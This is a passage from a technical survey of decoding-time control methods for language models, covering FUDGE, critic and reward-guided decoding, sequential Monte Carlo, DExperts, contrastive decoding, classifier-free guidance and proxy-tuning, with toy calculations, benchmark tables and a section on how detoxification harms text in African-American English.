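FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) trains an ordinary classifier on unfinished texts. Each labelled text becomes many training examples, one for every point at which it could break off, and all of them carry the label of the finished text. If 90% of the training texts that begin with "The service was fine" are positive, the best prediction for that beginning is 0.9. The classifier thus learns to predict the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, without generating any continuations.

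In the toy example, suppose the classifier gives values of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9 for the three possible words:

| | terrible | slow | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Predicted chance of a positive text | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| FUDGE | 0.204 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| With an exponent of 2 | 0.020 | 0.116 | 0.864 |

The products sum to 0.163, and dividing each by that total gives the FUDGE probabilities. "Fine" is now the most likely word, but "terrible" still comes up a fifth of the time because some texts recover from a bad start. The last row shows how much an exponent like GeDi's strengthens the preference. Yang and Klein kept the exponent at 1 to stay with Bayes' rule.

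FUDGE scores only the model's 200 most probable tokens to save time. It needs only the language model's output scores, so a user can later switch to a larger model that divides text into the same tokens. It can also control several attributes at once by adding the logarithms of their predicted probabilities, which is correct if the attributes are independent.

Yang and Klein tested this on a task that requires planning. They gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first, and end a sentence. FUDGE used a separate predictor for each requirement, trained on 10 million texts that GPT-2 had generated.

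| | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning, but its perplexity was clearly worse. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", it could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth. PPLM probably failed because its classifiers used GPT-2's last hidden layer, where information about metre and rhyme may be hard to extract, while FUDGE's used the text itself. Shakespeare's scores reflect the measures more than the poetry, because the automatic checker applied narrow rules and the models used to score grammar and perplexity had learned from modern English.

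A perfect predictor would also solve the dead-end problem, but FUDGE offers no guarantee, because its predictor can be wrong and the 200 tokens it considers may not include a suitable one.

### From attributes to rewards

Many qualities people want in a text, such as helpfulness, are matters of degree. Developers commonly measure them with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give better answers higher scores. To guide generation, the decoder must predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. In reinforcement learning, a function that makes this prediction is called a value function.

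Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, trained such a predictor, called a critic, by letting a frozen GPT-2 write texts and scoring the finished results. During generation, their method multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of two values, one with the token and one without:

p_guided(xₜ) = p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · V(x₁ … xₜ) / V(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

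In the toy example, the value before the next word is 0.163, the overall chance of a positive text. The ratio for "fine" is 0.9 / 0.163, or about 5.5, which raises its probability from 0.090 to 0.496. This matches FUDGE's result, with the constant in Bayes' rule written out. Including the constant lets the method adjust only the ten most probable tokens and still keep them on the same scale as the rest.

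On topic control, Kim and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 and a perplexity of 17.2 for their critic, compared with 0.78 and 69.1 for FUDGE. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because they copied FUDGE's from earlier work and used human judges for their own success rate. Their head-to-head test, in which annotators compared pairs of texts, is better evidence. Annotators found the critic's text more relevant to the topic in 53% of pairs and FUDGE's in 32%, and found the critic's more fluent in 46% and FUDGE's in 34%.

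Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended the idea to any numerical reward. Their value V is the average reward of the finished answer if the original model writes the rest, and the decoder draws from

p_guided(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · exp(λ · V(x₁ … xₜ))

where λ is the control strength. They proved that this rule makes the best trade at each token between expected reward and KL divergence from the original model, a goal it shares with a common form of reinforcement learning.

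Mudgal and colleagues' rule looks like FUDGE's but can behave differently. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the attribute probability, and an opening leads half the time to a text with attribute probability 0.9 and half the time to one with 0.01. FUDGE averages the probabilities and gives the opening a factor of 0.455. At λ = 1, Mudgal and colleagues' rule averages the logarithms and then exponentiates, which gives a factor of only 0.095. Their rule therefore penalizes openings that might lead to a text with low attribute probability much more strongly, and it does not reproduce the conditional distribution p(x | a).

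There are two ways to train the value predictor. The first, taken from FUDGE, trains it to predict the final reward from every prefix of a finished answer. Mudgal and colleagues showed that, if the original model wrote the training answers, this converges to the same kind of solution as training on the true values. The second trains the predictor so that its value at each point matches the average value one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities.

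In tests with small versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model, token-by-token guidance lengthened answers efficiently but did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. The predictors matched human preferences in only about 63% of held-out comparisons, compared with 71% for the reward model. Guidance worked better in blocks, where the model generated K possible continuations of up to 32 tokens, kept the one with the highest predicted value and continued from there. For answer length, six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-50, which generates 50 complete answers and keeps the best. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the block method still did worse than best-of-K. The predictors also worked with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining.

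#### Scoring unfinished answers

Guiding generation with a reward model can take a lot of computation, the same problem that GeDi addressed. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) reduces this computation with a small reward model that processes text only from left to right. The model can reuse its computations for earlier tokens, so it processes just one new token for each candidate. It is trained to predict a text's final score from each prefix of that text.

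A method called ARGS skips this training and applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that the resulting scores may be arbitrary, because the reward model's training data compares only complete answers and doesn't constrain the scores of partial ones.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tested how much this matters, using Qwen3-1.7B and 100 prompts of each type. A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores being better:

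| | Harmful requests | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| ARGS | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Value predictor, FUDGE-style training | 12.99 | 3.13 |
| Value predictor, averaged training | 16.25 | 5.53 |

ARGS made answers to general instructions far worse than they were without guidance. The method in the last row uses a new training rule, which requires only that the average of the predictions across an answer match its final reward. Hu and colleagues found that FUDGE-style training tended to give nearly the same value to every token after the first few. Their rule allows the values to vary more, but it doesn't require any particular value to equal the expected reward, so the support for it comes from the results.

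They also found that guiding every token can be unnecessary and even harmful. Their method intervenes only where the model is uncertain, that is, where it spreads its probability over many tokens. Guiding 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best balance of quality and efficiency. With as few as 20% of tokens guided, Qwen3 base models matched or beat the developer's own instruction-tuned versions in several tests. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) applies PPLM's idea in a similarly selective way. It uses the reward model's gradient to choose "nudging tokens" and inserts them at only a few positions.

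Control strength is still hard to set when a developer wants answers to be both helpful and safe, because each goal has its own score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates the trade-off between them from a safety constraint instead of requiring manual tuning. The combined score can then guide any of the decoding methods above.

### Following many candidates at once

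All token-by-token methods depend on good predictions from unfinished text. They also rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 at every step, which hides how well the text as a whole is going. If every possible next token is bad, the decoder still picks one and continues.

Sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method from statistics, addresses this by developing a group of partial texts in parallel. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to large language models at a cost similar to that of beam search. Each partial text, or particle, has a weight, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

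1. Extend every text by a token, or by a longer unit such as a line of code.
2. Multiply each text's weight by the ratio of its new score to its old one.
3. Resample the group by drawing texts with probability proportional to their weights. Promising texts are then likely to appear several times and poor ones to disappear, after which all the weights become equal again.

Suppose we sample the next word for 20 copies of "The service was" from the unguided model and get 13 copies of "terrible", 5 of "slow" and 2 of "fine". If the classifier scores these texts 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9, resampling in proportion to the scores leaves about 4, 6 and 10 copies on average, close to the proportions given by Bayes' rule. If one of the "terrible" texts then continues "until the new owners arrived" and its score rises from 0.05 to 0.8, its weight grows sixteenfold.

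Early mistakes do less damage because multiplying the ratios along a text cancels every intermediate score and leaves only the score of the finished text. With enough candidates, the results therefore approach the target distribution even if the intermediate scores were poor. When the decoder also applies a mask, the algorithm multiplies the weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place. A text that has reached a dead end loses weight as the mask removes more of its likely continuations.

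The number of candidates needed can be large, however, because resampling cannot recover a good opening that was never sampled. With 10 candidates, there is a 39% chance that none begins with "fine"; with 50, the chance is below 1%.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used the method to add checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing unfinished code. They tested it with ten candidates on Llama 3 models:

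| | Model alone | Grammar mask | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a plan (accuracy) | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Python for data science (accuracy) | 21.3% | not used | 40.7% |
| Database queries (accuracy) | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Designing molecules (drug-likeness score) | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |

Much of this improvement comes from the extra information in the checks. For the planning task, the check ran a known correct plan and compared the outcome with the stated goal, and for data science it ran the code on a test case. An ordinary user may not have a correct plan or a test case. Correcting the distortion caused by the mask helped less. That correction alone raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% and made no significant difference on the planning task. The extra checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

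*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the method to language-teaching software, using Loula and colleagues' program library to control the grammar of text that small models write for learners.

#### Looking ahead

A group of candidates is more useful if each one's weight reflects how the text is likely to turn out. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) learns functions that estimate this future reward, bringing value predictors like FUDGE's into the sampling method. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra training by generating and scoring short continuations. To save computation, they do this only for low-reward duplicates after a resampling step. For each duplicate, the model proposes an alternative to the latest block of text, and the algorithm compares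 the likely futures of the two versions before deciding which to keep.

They tested the method with 16 candidates on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of programming problems solved in HumanEval and of mathematics problems solved in MATH500. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

| | HumanEval | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.9% | 49.8% |
| Best-of-N | 60.9% | 65.0% |
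| Sequential Monte Carlo with rewards | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| The same with lookahead | 87.8% | 79.0% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 56.1% | 74.0% |

The rise from 32.9% to 87.8% overstates what better sampling alone can do. On HumanEval, the rewards came from running unit tests on the code, which provided very informative feedback that the unguided model did not have. In the scaling test, best-of-N ranked its answers by the model's own probabilities, without test results. The GRPO model was trained on mathematics, so its programming score is a weak comparison too. The fairest comparison is between the two sequential Monte Carlo rows, which used the same rewards and the same number of candidates. Adding lookahead and replacing weak blocks together raised scores by about 9 points on programming and 8 on mathematics.

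The full method improved further with more computation. On 82 of the programming tasks, it solved 94% when allowed to generate about 144,000 tokens per problem, while the version without lookahead levelled off at 73%.

#### Diffusion language models

Recent work extends guidance to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes best-of-n as prone to overoptimism and plain sequential Monte Carlo as prone to weight degeneracy, in which a few candidates take almost all the weight. To address these familiar problems, it proposes nested sequential Monte Carlo, which runs one sampling procedure inside another.

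Computation time is a problem here as well. In tests reported in *FastGuide* (2026), step-by-step guidance improved the best answer by 0.6 to 1.0 reward points over unguided best-of-N, but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. FastGuide makes guidance 2.8 to 4.4 times faster by reusing earlier computations. Its rewards stayed within 0.75 points of the slower version's, but a loss near that limit would cancel most of the gain from guidance.

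## Combining expert and anti-expert models, from 2021

GeDi runs a small language model twice to estimate the attribute probability p(a | x), then uses the estimate to reweight a larger model. A more direct approach skips the estimate and multiplies the models' own probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton described such a combination, called a product of experts, in 2002. For each token, it multiplies the probabilities from all the models and rescales the results to sum to 1:

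p(token) ∝ p₁(token) · p₂(token) · …

Multiplying the models' probabilities, rather than averaging them, lets any one model effectively rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, the average is about 0.25, but the product is only 0.0005. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the combination takes almost no additional compute once the models have run.

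### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, added a model whose probabilities the formula divides by. Their method, DExperts (short for Decoding-time Experts), uses three language models. The base model is the one that someone wants to control. The expert has learned from text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert from text with the unwanted one. All three process the same context and produce logits z, z⁺ and z⁻, which the decoder combines:

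new logits = z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here α is the control strength. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the difference z⁺ − z⁻ changes with every new token of context.

The softmax exponentiates the new logits, which turns the sum into a product:

exp(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)) = exp(z) · (exp(z⁺) / exp(z⁻))^α

For each model, the exponential of a token's logit is the token's probability times a total over the whole vocabulary. That total is the same for every token, so it cancels when the decoder rescales the results. What remains is

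p_new ∝ p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

A token therefore gains probability if the expert finds it likelier than the anti-expert does. Suppose the differences z⁺ − z⁻ in the toy example are −2 for "terrible", 0 for "slow" and 2 for "fine":

| | terrible | slow | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New logit, α = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Base probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probability, α = 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
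| Probability, α = 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Probability, α = 2 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 |

At α = 1, the distribution is exactly reversed. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, so a pair of models built to remove toxicity can also produce it.

The ratio p⁺ / p⁻ has no upper limit, which is a problem for very improbable tokens. Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of one in a million in the base model, 10⁻⁴ in the expert and 10⁻⁸ in the anti-expert. At α = 2, its factor is 10⁸ and its product is 100, compared with 0.245 for "slow". The decoder would almost always pick the nonsensical token because of two tiny probabilities that neither model estimates reliably.

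DExperts avoids this by first applying the nucleus sampling cutoff to the base model. It sets the logits of all tokens outside the nucleus to minus infinity and only then adds the experts' difference. As a result, the experts can't restore a token that the cutoff has removed. With p = 0.9, the nucleus in the toy example contains only "terrible" and "slow", so DExperts could never write "fine", however large α was.

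### The 2021 detoxification test

To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert on public comments rated by human annotators. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the expert learned from 1.4 million comments that no annotator called toxic. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and α was 2. They used each method to generate 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, except PPLM, which they ran on only 1,000 openings because it was so slow. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

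| | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 |
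| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity far more than further training did, at nearly the same perplexity. The contrast between the expert and the anti-expert matters more than either model alone. The non-toxic expert by itself was almost as toxic as GPT-2 and less fluent. In the full method, the subtraction cancels what the two models share, such as the style of online comments. The version with only an anti-expert uses the base model in place of the expert, so that style does not cancel, and its text was less fluent and less varied.

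Human raters compared single continuations from 120 of the openings. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and the two about equally fluent. This difference looks modest next to the fall from 0.520 to 0.128, which is in the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If the continuations were independent, the chance that any single one is toxic would have fallen from about 2.9% to 0.5%, so raters could have seen a large difference in few pairs.

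DExperts needed little data. With experts trained on about 41,000 tokens each, or roughly 650 comments, it reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level after three minutes of training on one graphics processor. It also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could reach only through OpenAI's interface. Although the interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) replicated the method on RealToxicityPrompts, where toxicity fell from 4.2% to zero.

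#### Why PPLM did so badly

PPLM's result is hard to reconcile with the 2020 test, in which its toxicity probability on non-toxic openings was 0.17. That test used fewer continuations, but this explains only part of the gap, since correcting for it raises the figure to 0.37 at most.

The set-up also differed, because GPT-2 Large has wider internal vectors than the model for which Dathathri and colleagues built PPLM's classifier, so Liu and colleagues had to train a new one. They chose the step size and number of steps for the best balance between toxicity and fluency on just 20 openings. A sample that small could easily have favoured a setting that was too weak. PPLM did change the text, since perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6, but it didn't make the text less toxic.

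Neither test separates these causes, but PPLM's results on sentiment varied just as much between papers. Liu and colleagues found that it made only 53% of continuations positive on neutral openings, where chance is 50%, with a perplexity of 142, but they had not tuned its settings for sentiment. In *Air-Decoding*, which used the smaller GPT-2 Medium and different openings, PPLM reached 69% accuracy with a perplexity of 35. The 2021 figure is therefore weak evidence against gradient guidance in general, though a method that depends so heavily on its settings is less useful.

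#### When an anti-expert is not enough

Sentiment was a harder test for DExperts because avoiding one attribute does not necessarily produce its opposite. Liu and colleagues collected prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative, then tried to steer new continuations towards positive sentiment. With experts trained on a few thousand film reviews each, DExperts made 36% of the continuations positive, compared with 27% for GeDi. With only a negative anti-expert, the share was 4%.

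The positive expert alone did better than either method, at 44%, but its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for DExperts. The expert tended to turn every opening into a film review. Human raters still preferred DExperts to all the other methods tested, including unmodified GPT-2, for both positivity and fluency on these openings.

### Contrasting a large model with a small one

Training an anti-expert requires examples of the unwanted attribute. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, noticed that for general writing quality a suitable anti-expert already exists. Small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so a small model can supply the behaviour to subtract. In contrastive decoding, the large model is the expert, the small one is the "amateur", and each token's score is

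score = log p_expert − log p_amateur, if p_expert is at least a tenth of the top token's probability; otherwise −∞

The decoder then uses beam search to find a high-scoring text.

The condition serves the same purpose as the cut in DExperts, and Li and colleagues give an example of why it is necessary. In one context, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the amateur gave it only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it scored higher than any sensible word. The opposite problem arises when both models are right. After "unic", both give about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn", so the difference is almost zero and worse tokens score higher. The condition also solves this, because no other token reaches a tenth of 0.99.

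Removing the condition lowered MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, from 0.92 to 0.01. With the condition, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For stories from GPT-2 XL, however, raters preferred nucleus sampling for fluency.

The amateur model must make the errors that the method is meant to remove. A model that predicts each word from only the two before it makes too many other errors, and using one as the amateur lowered MAUVE to 0.73. The method also failed on summarisation, where even a small trained model writes good summaries, so subtracting its predictions removes useful information.

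Wang and colleagues describe the family with one formula:

new logits = z⁺ + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

This is DExperts with only an anti-expert, where z⁺ comes from the base model. As α grows, the difference outweighs the first term, and the ranking approaches Li and colleagues' score. Contrastive decoding is therefore like using a very large α, which explains why it relies so heavily on the cut.

### Contrasting two prompts

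The two sets of logits can even come from the same model. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, compares a model's predictions with and without a prompt. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to text. If c is the prompt and γ the control strength, the decoder computes

new log-probability = log p(token) + γ · [log p(token | c) − log p(token)]

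At γ = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Suppose an instruction to be positive changes the toy logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. "Terrible" is still the most likely word, with probability 0.506. At γ = 3 the logits become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and "fine" is now the most likely word, also with probability 0.506.

The term that normally has no prompt can instead use a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid. In a chatbot test, Sanchez and colleagues used the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as c. At γ = 3, raters judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons, and it was just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4. The study's 611 votes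 were spread across several values of γ, so the exact value that works best is uncertain.

Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. At γ = 1.5, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters predicted the last word of a passage correctly 81.3% of the time, up from 73.6%, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. A small programming model solved 11.8% of tasks on the first attempt at γ = 1.1, up from 11.0%, but only 8.6% at γ = 2. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell at every γ above 1, because guidance makes the attempts more alike.

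Guidance needs two passes per token, so the same computation could instead run a model about twice as large. Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference between the two options on five of nine benchmarks, and each did better on two of the other four. Guidance may therefore be useful when memory is limited, but it has no clear advantage when computing time is limited.

### Proxy-tuning

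DExperts can also transfer the effect of training from one model to another. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used a small model before and after instruction tuning as the anti-expert and expert:

new logits = z_large + (z_small, tuned − z_small, untuned)

If tuning changes a small model's logits roughly as it would change a large model's, the result approximates a tuned large model. This doesn't require training the large model or having access to its weights.

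The main test used Llama 2 models. The two small models had seven billion parameters each, and the large model had 70 billion. Win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| | Win rate on open-ended instructions | School mathematics | Toxic continuations | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model alone | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
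| Large untuned model | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| Large model, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| Large model, directly tuned | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% |

Counting a fifth, multiple-choice test, Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned large models. This average overstates the method's benefit. The small tuned model alone closes about 76% of the gap on the same average, so much of the improvement is what that model could already do. On mathematics, proxy-tuning closed only 53% of the gap, but on truthfulness it beat direct tuning.

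Grouping the terms differently shows what the large model contributes:

new logits = z_small, tuned + (z_large − z_small, untuned)

Proxy-tuning is equivalent to taking the small tuned model and adding a contrastive-decoding term that represents the benefit of size. If that term adds nothing useful, the result may be no better than the small model alone, as happened with programming. The small code model solved 68.9% of the problems in one test and 53.6% in another, while the proxy-tuned 70-billion model solved 70.7% and 50.6%. The large model reached 89.2% and 67.6% when it was trained directly.

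A large model can also pick up the small expert's answer format without the reasoning needed to get the answer right. When Liu and colleagues used an expert trained on mathematics problems, over 99.7% of the large models' answers ended with the expert's marker for a final result. In one of their examples, a 13-billion-parameter model followed the format but incorrectly calculated 13 − 28 as 15.

Proxy-tuning also improved GPT-3.5, but only slightly, raising its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent news from 54.2% to 56.5%. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because OpenAI's interface showed only the five most probable tokens. They had trained the expert on articles retrieved for those same questions, so an expert trained on general news would probably help less.

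Training the large model directly may be the better choice for anyone with access to its weights. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the network, beat proxy-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter model in trivia (75.3% against 62.7%) and mathematics (63.0% against 53.9%). But training the small expert for proxy-tuning took about a fifteenth as long as LoRA training.

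Researchers have since applied proxy-tuning to models that process images. *ProxyThinker* (2025) uses a small visual reasoning model to guide a larger one. Every control strength from 0.1 to 1.0 improved on the larger model alone, and the best one matched a directly trained model with 32 billion parameters. This result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the best strength was chosen using the test results. As the strength approached 1.5, accuracy moved back towards that of the small reasoning model.

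### Shared vocabularies and extra passes

Adding logits token by token makes sense only if the models divide text into the same tokens. If entry 500 means "fine" in one model and "table" in another, adding their logits is meaningless. This rules out many pairings, since developers often build their own vocabularies. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the problem by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit all the models share. It used a pair of OLMo 2 models with one billion parameters to proxy-tune Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned one.

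Another workaround is to save the generated text and train another model on it, which builds the control into that model's weights. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model before and after instruction tuning, then uses the output to train other models of any size or architecture. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses contrastive decoding to rewrite training text so that it is less toxic but keeps its meaning.

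Combining models slows generation by an amount that depends on their sizes and how they are run. In the 2021 test, DExperts took 0.19 to 0.33 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.09 for GPT-2 Large alone and 25 for PPLM. The slowdown was much larger in the 2026 replication, from about 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Proxy-tuning took 2.4 times as long as direct tuning with a 13-billion-parameter model but 1.5 times as long with a 70-billion-parameter one, because the two small models add proportionally less computation to a larger model. Running all three models in parallel removes most of the delay but needs three processors.

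Speculative decoding is a newer way to save time. A faster model drafts several tokens, and the full system checks them all at once. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the draft should take the amateur into account. They found no consistent benefit, because the amateur's correction is usually smaller than the drafting model's errors. Their method therefore uses the amateur only in the check. It makes contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast with models of about eight billion parameters, without changing the output distribution.

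### What happens at high strength

Every method in this family gets worse if the control is too strong. In DExperts, perplexity rose steadily with α, and Liu, Sap and colleagues stopped at 3.2 for sentiment because raising it further reduced fluency more for a smaller gain in control. When a user wants two attributes, stronger control can also improve one and harm the other. In proxy-tuning, answers became more truthful as α rose, but the share that were informative peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because a strongly tuned model declines to answer more often.

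*Air-Decoding* describes a more abrupt failure, which it calls attribute collapse. Beyond a critical control strength, fluency drops rapidly and the text fills with words associated with the target attribute. One negative book review generated with DExperts mostly repeated "waste of time" and "stupid".

*Air-Decoding* traces this to the gap in attribute probability between attribute words and ordinary ones. Suppose that after "The painting", a positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while a negative model gives "good" 0.01 and "of" 0.05. GeDi then calculates an attribute probability of 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". At a control strength of 10, this favors "good" over "of" by a factor of about 7,000, even though "The painting good" is ungrammatical.

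The remedy is to replace each probability p from the two models with −1 / ln p before comparing them. This keeps the tokens in the same order but brings their values closer together. The attribute probabilities become 0.667 and 0.46, and the factor at strength 10 falls to about 40.

*Air-Decoding* compared the methods on sentiment with GPT-2 Medium, with human ratings of fluency from 1 to 5:

| | Accuracy | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
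|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| *Air-Decoding* | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

The gain in fluency is large, and the human ratings support it. The explanation is less convincing, because the sentiment test used a strength of 140, at which even the narrower gap between "good" and "of" would give "good" an overwhelming advantage. *Air-Decoding* does not settle the fundamental reason why the remedy works. In detoxification, the remedy made the text more fluent but also more toxic.

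## What detoxification tests showed about quality, bias and measurement

A detoxified model can have a good average perplexity and still handle one kind of harmless text much worse than before. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for this problem in the language of minority groups. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic. All four methods used training data from the same collection of online comments, which human annotators had labelled for toxicity.

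### Harmless text that classifiers mistake for toxic

In the main test, Xu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on existing tweets instead of having it generate text. They compared tweets in African-American English with versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English. A third set of tweets contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They used Perspective API to separate toxic tweets from harmless ones.

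Detoxification raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended, and raised it less on harmless tweets in White-aligned English. The increase was disproportionately large on harmless tweets from the other two sets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Some increase was likely in any case because the methods had learned from website comments rather than tweets, but all three sets came from Twitter, so this difference does not readily explain the gap between them.

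Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 when Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's control strength ω. A model that avoids a word gives it almost no probability, and one such word can make the perplexity of a whole tweet enormous, so the ratio does not mean that GeDi's output became hundreds of times worse. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a strength of only 0.3.

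Human ratings are a better guide to what users would notice. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but most also reduced quality. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's, and only further training avoided a loss of fluency. Results were consistently worse for prompts in African-American English, where annotators preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as they did for White-aligned prompts. GeDi continued one of the African-American English tweets with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample was small, but the ratings were consistent with the perplexity test.

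Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two sources of spurious correlations in the labels. Annotators who do not know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" appear more often in toxic examples than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity. Further training on comments labelled non-toxic has the same flaw, even without a classifier, because those comments contain too little of the dialect and too few of these words.

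Guidance then turns a small error in the classifier into a large one in the text. Suppose a classifier gives two equally harmless phrasings, one in each dialect, a 90% and an 80% chance of being non-toxic. Guided decoding multiplies each phrasing's probability by its estimate raised to the power ω. At ω = 1, the first phrasing's probability relative to the second's grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. At ω = 30, the factor is 1.125³⁰, or about 34. A moderator who used the same classifier to delete comments rated below 50% would keep both phrasings, so the error would go unnoticed.

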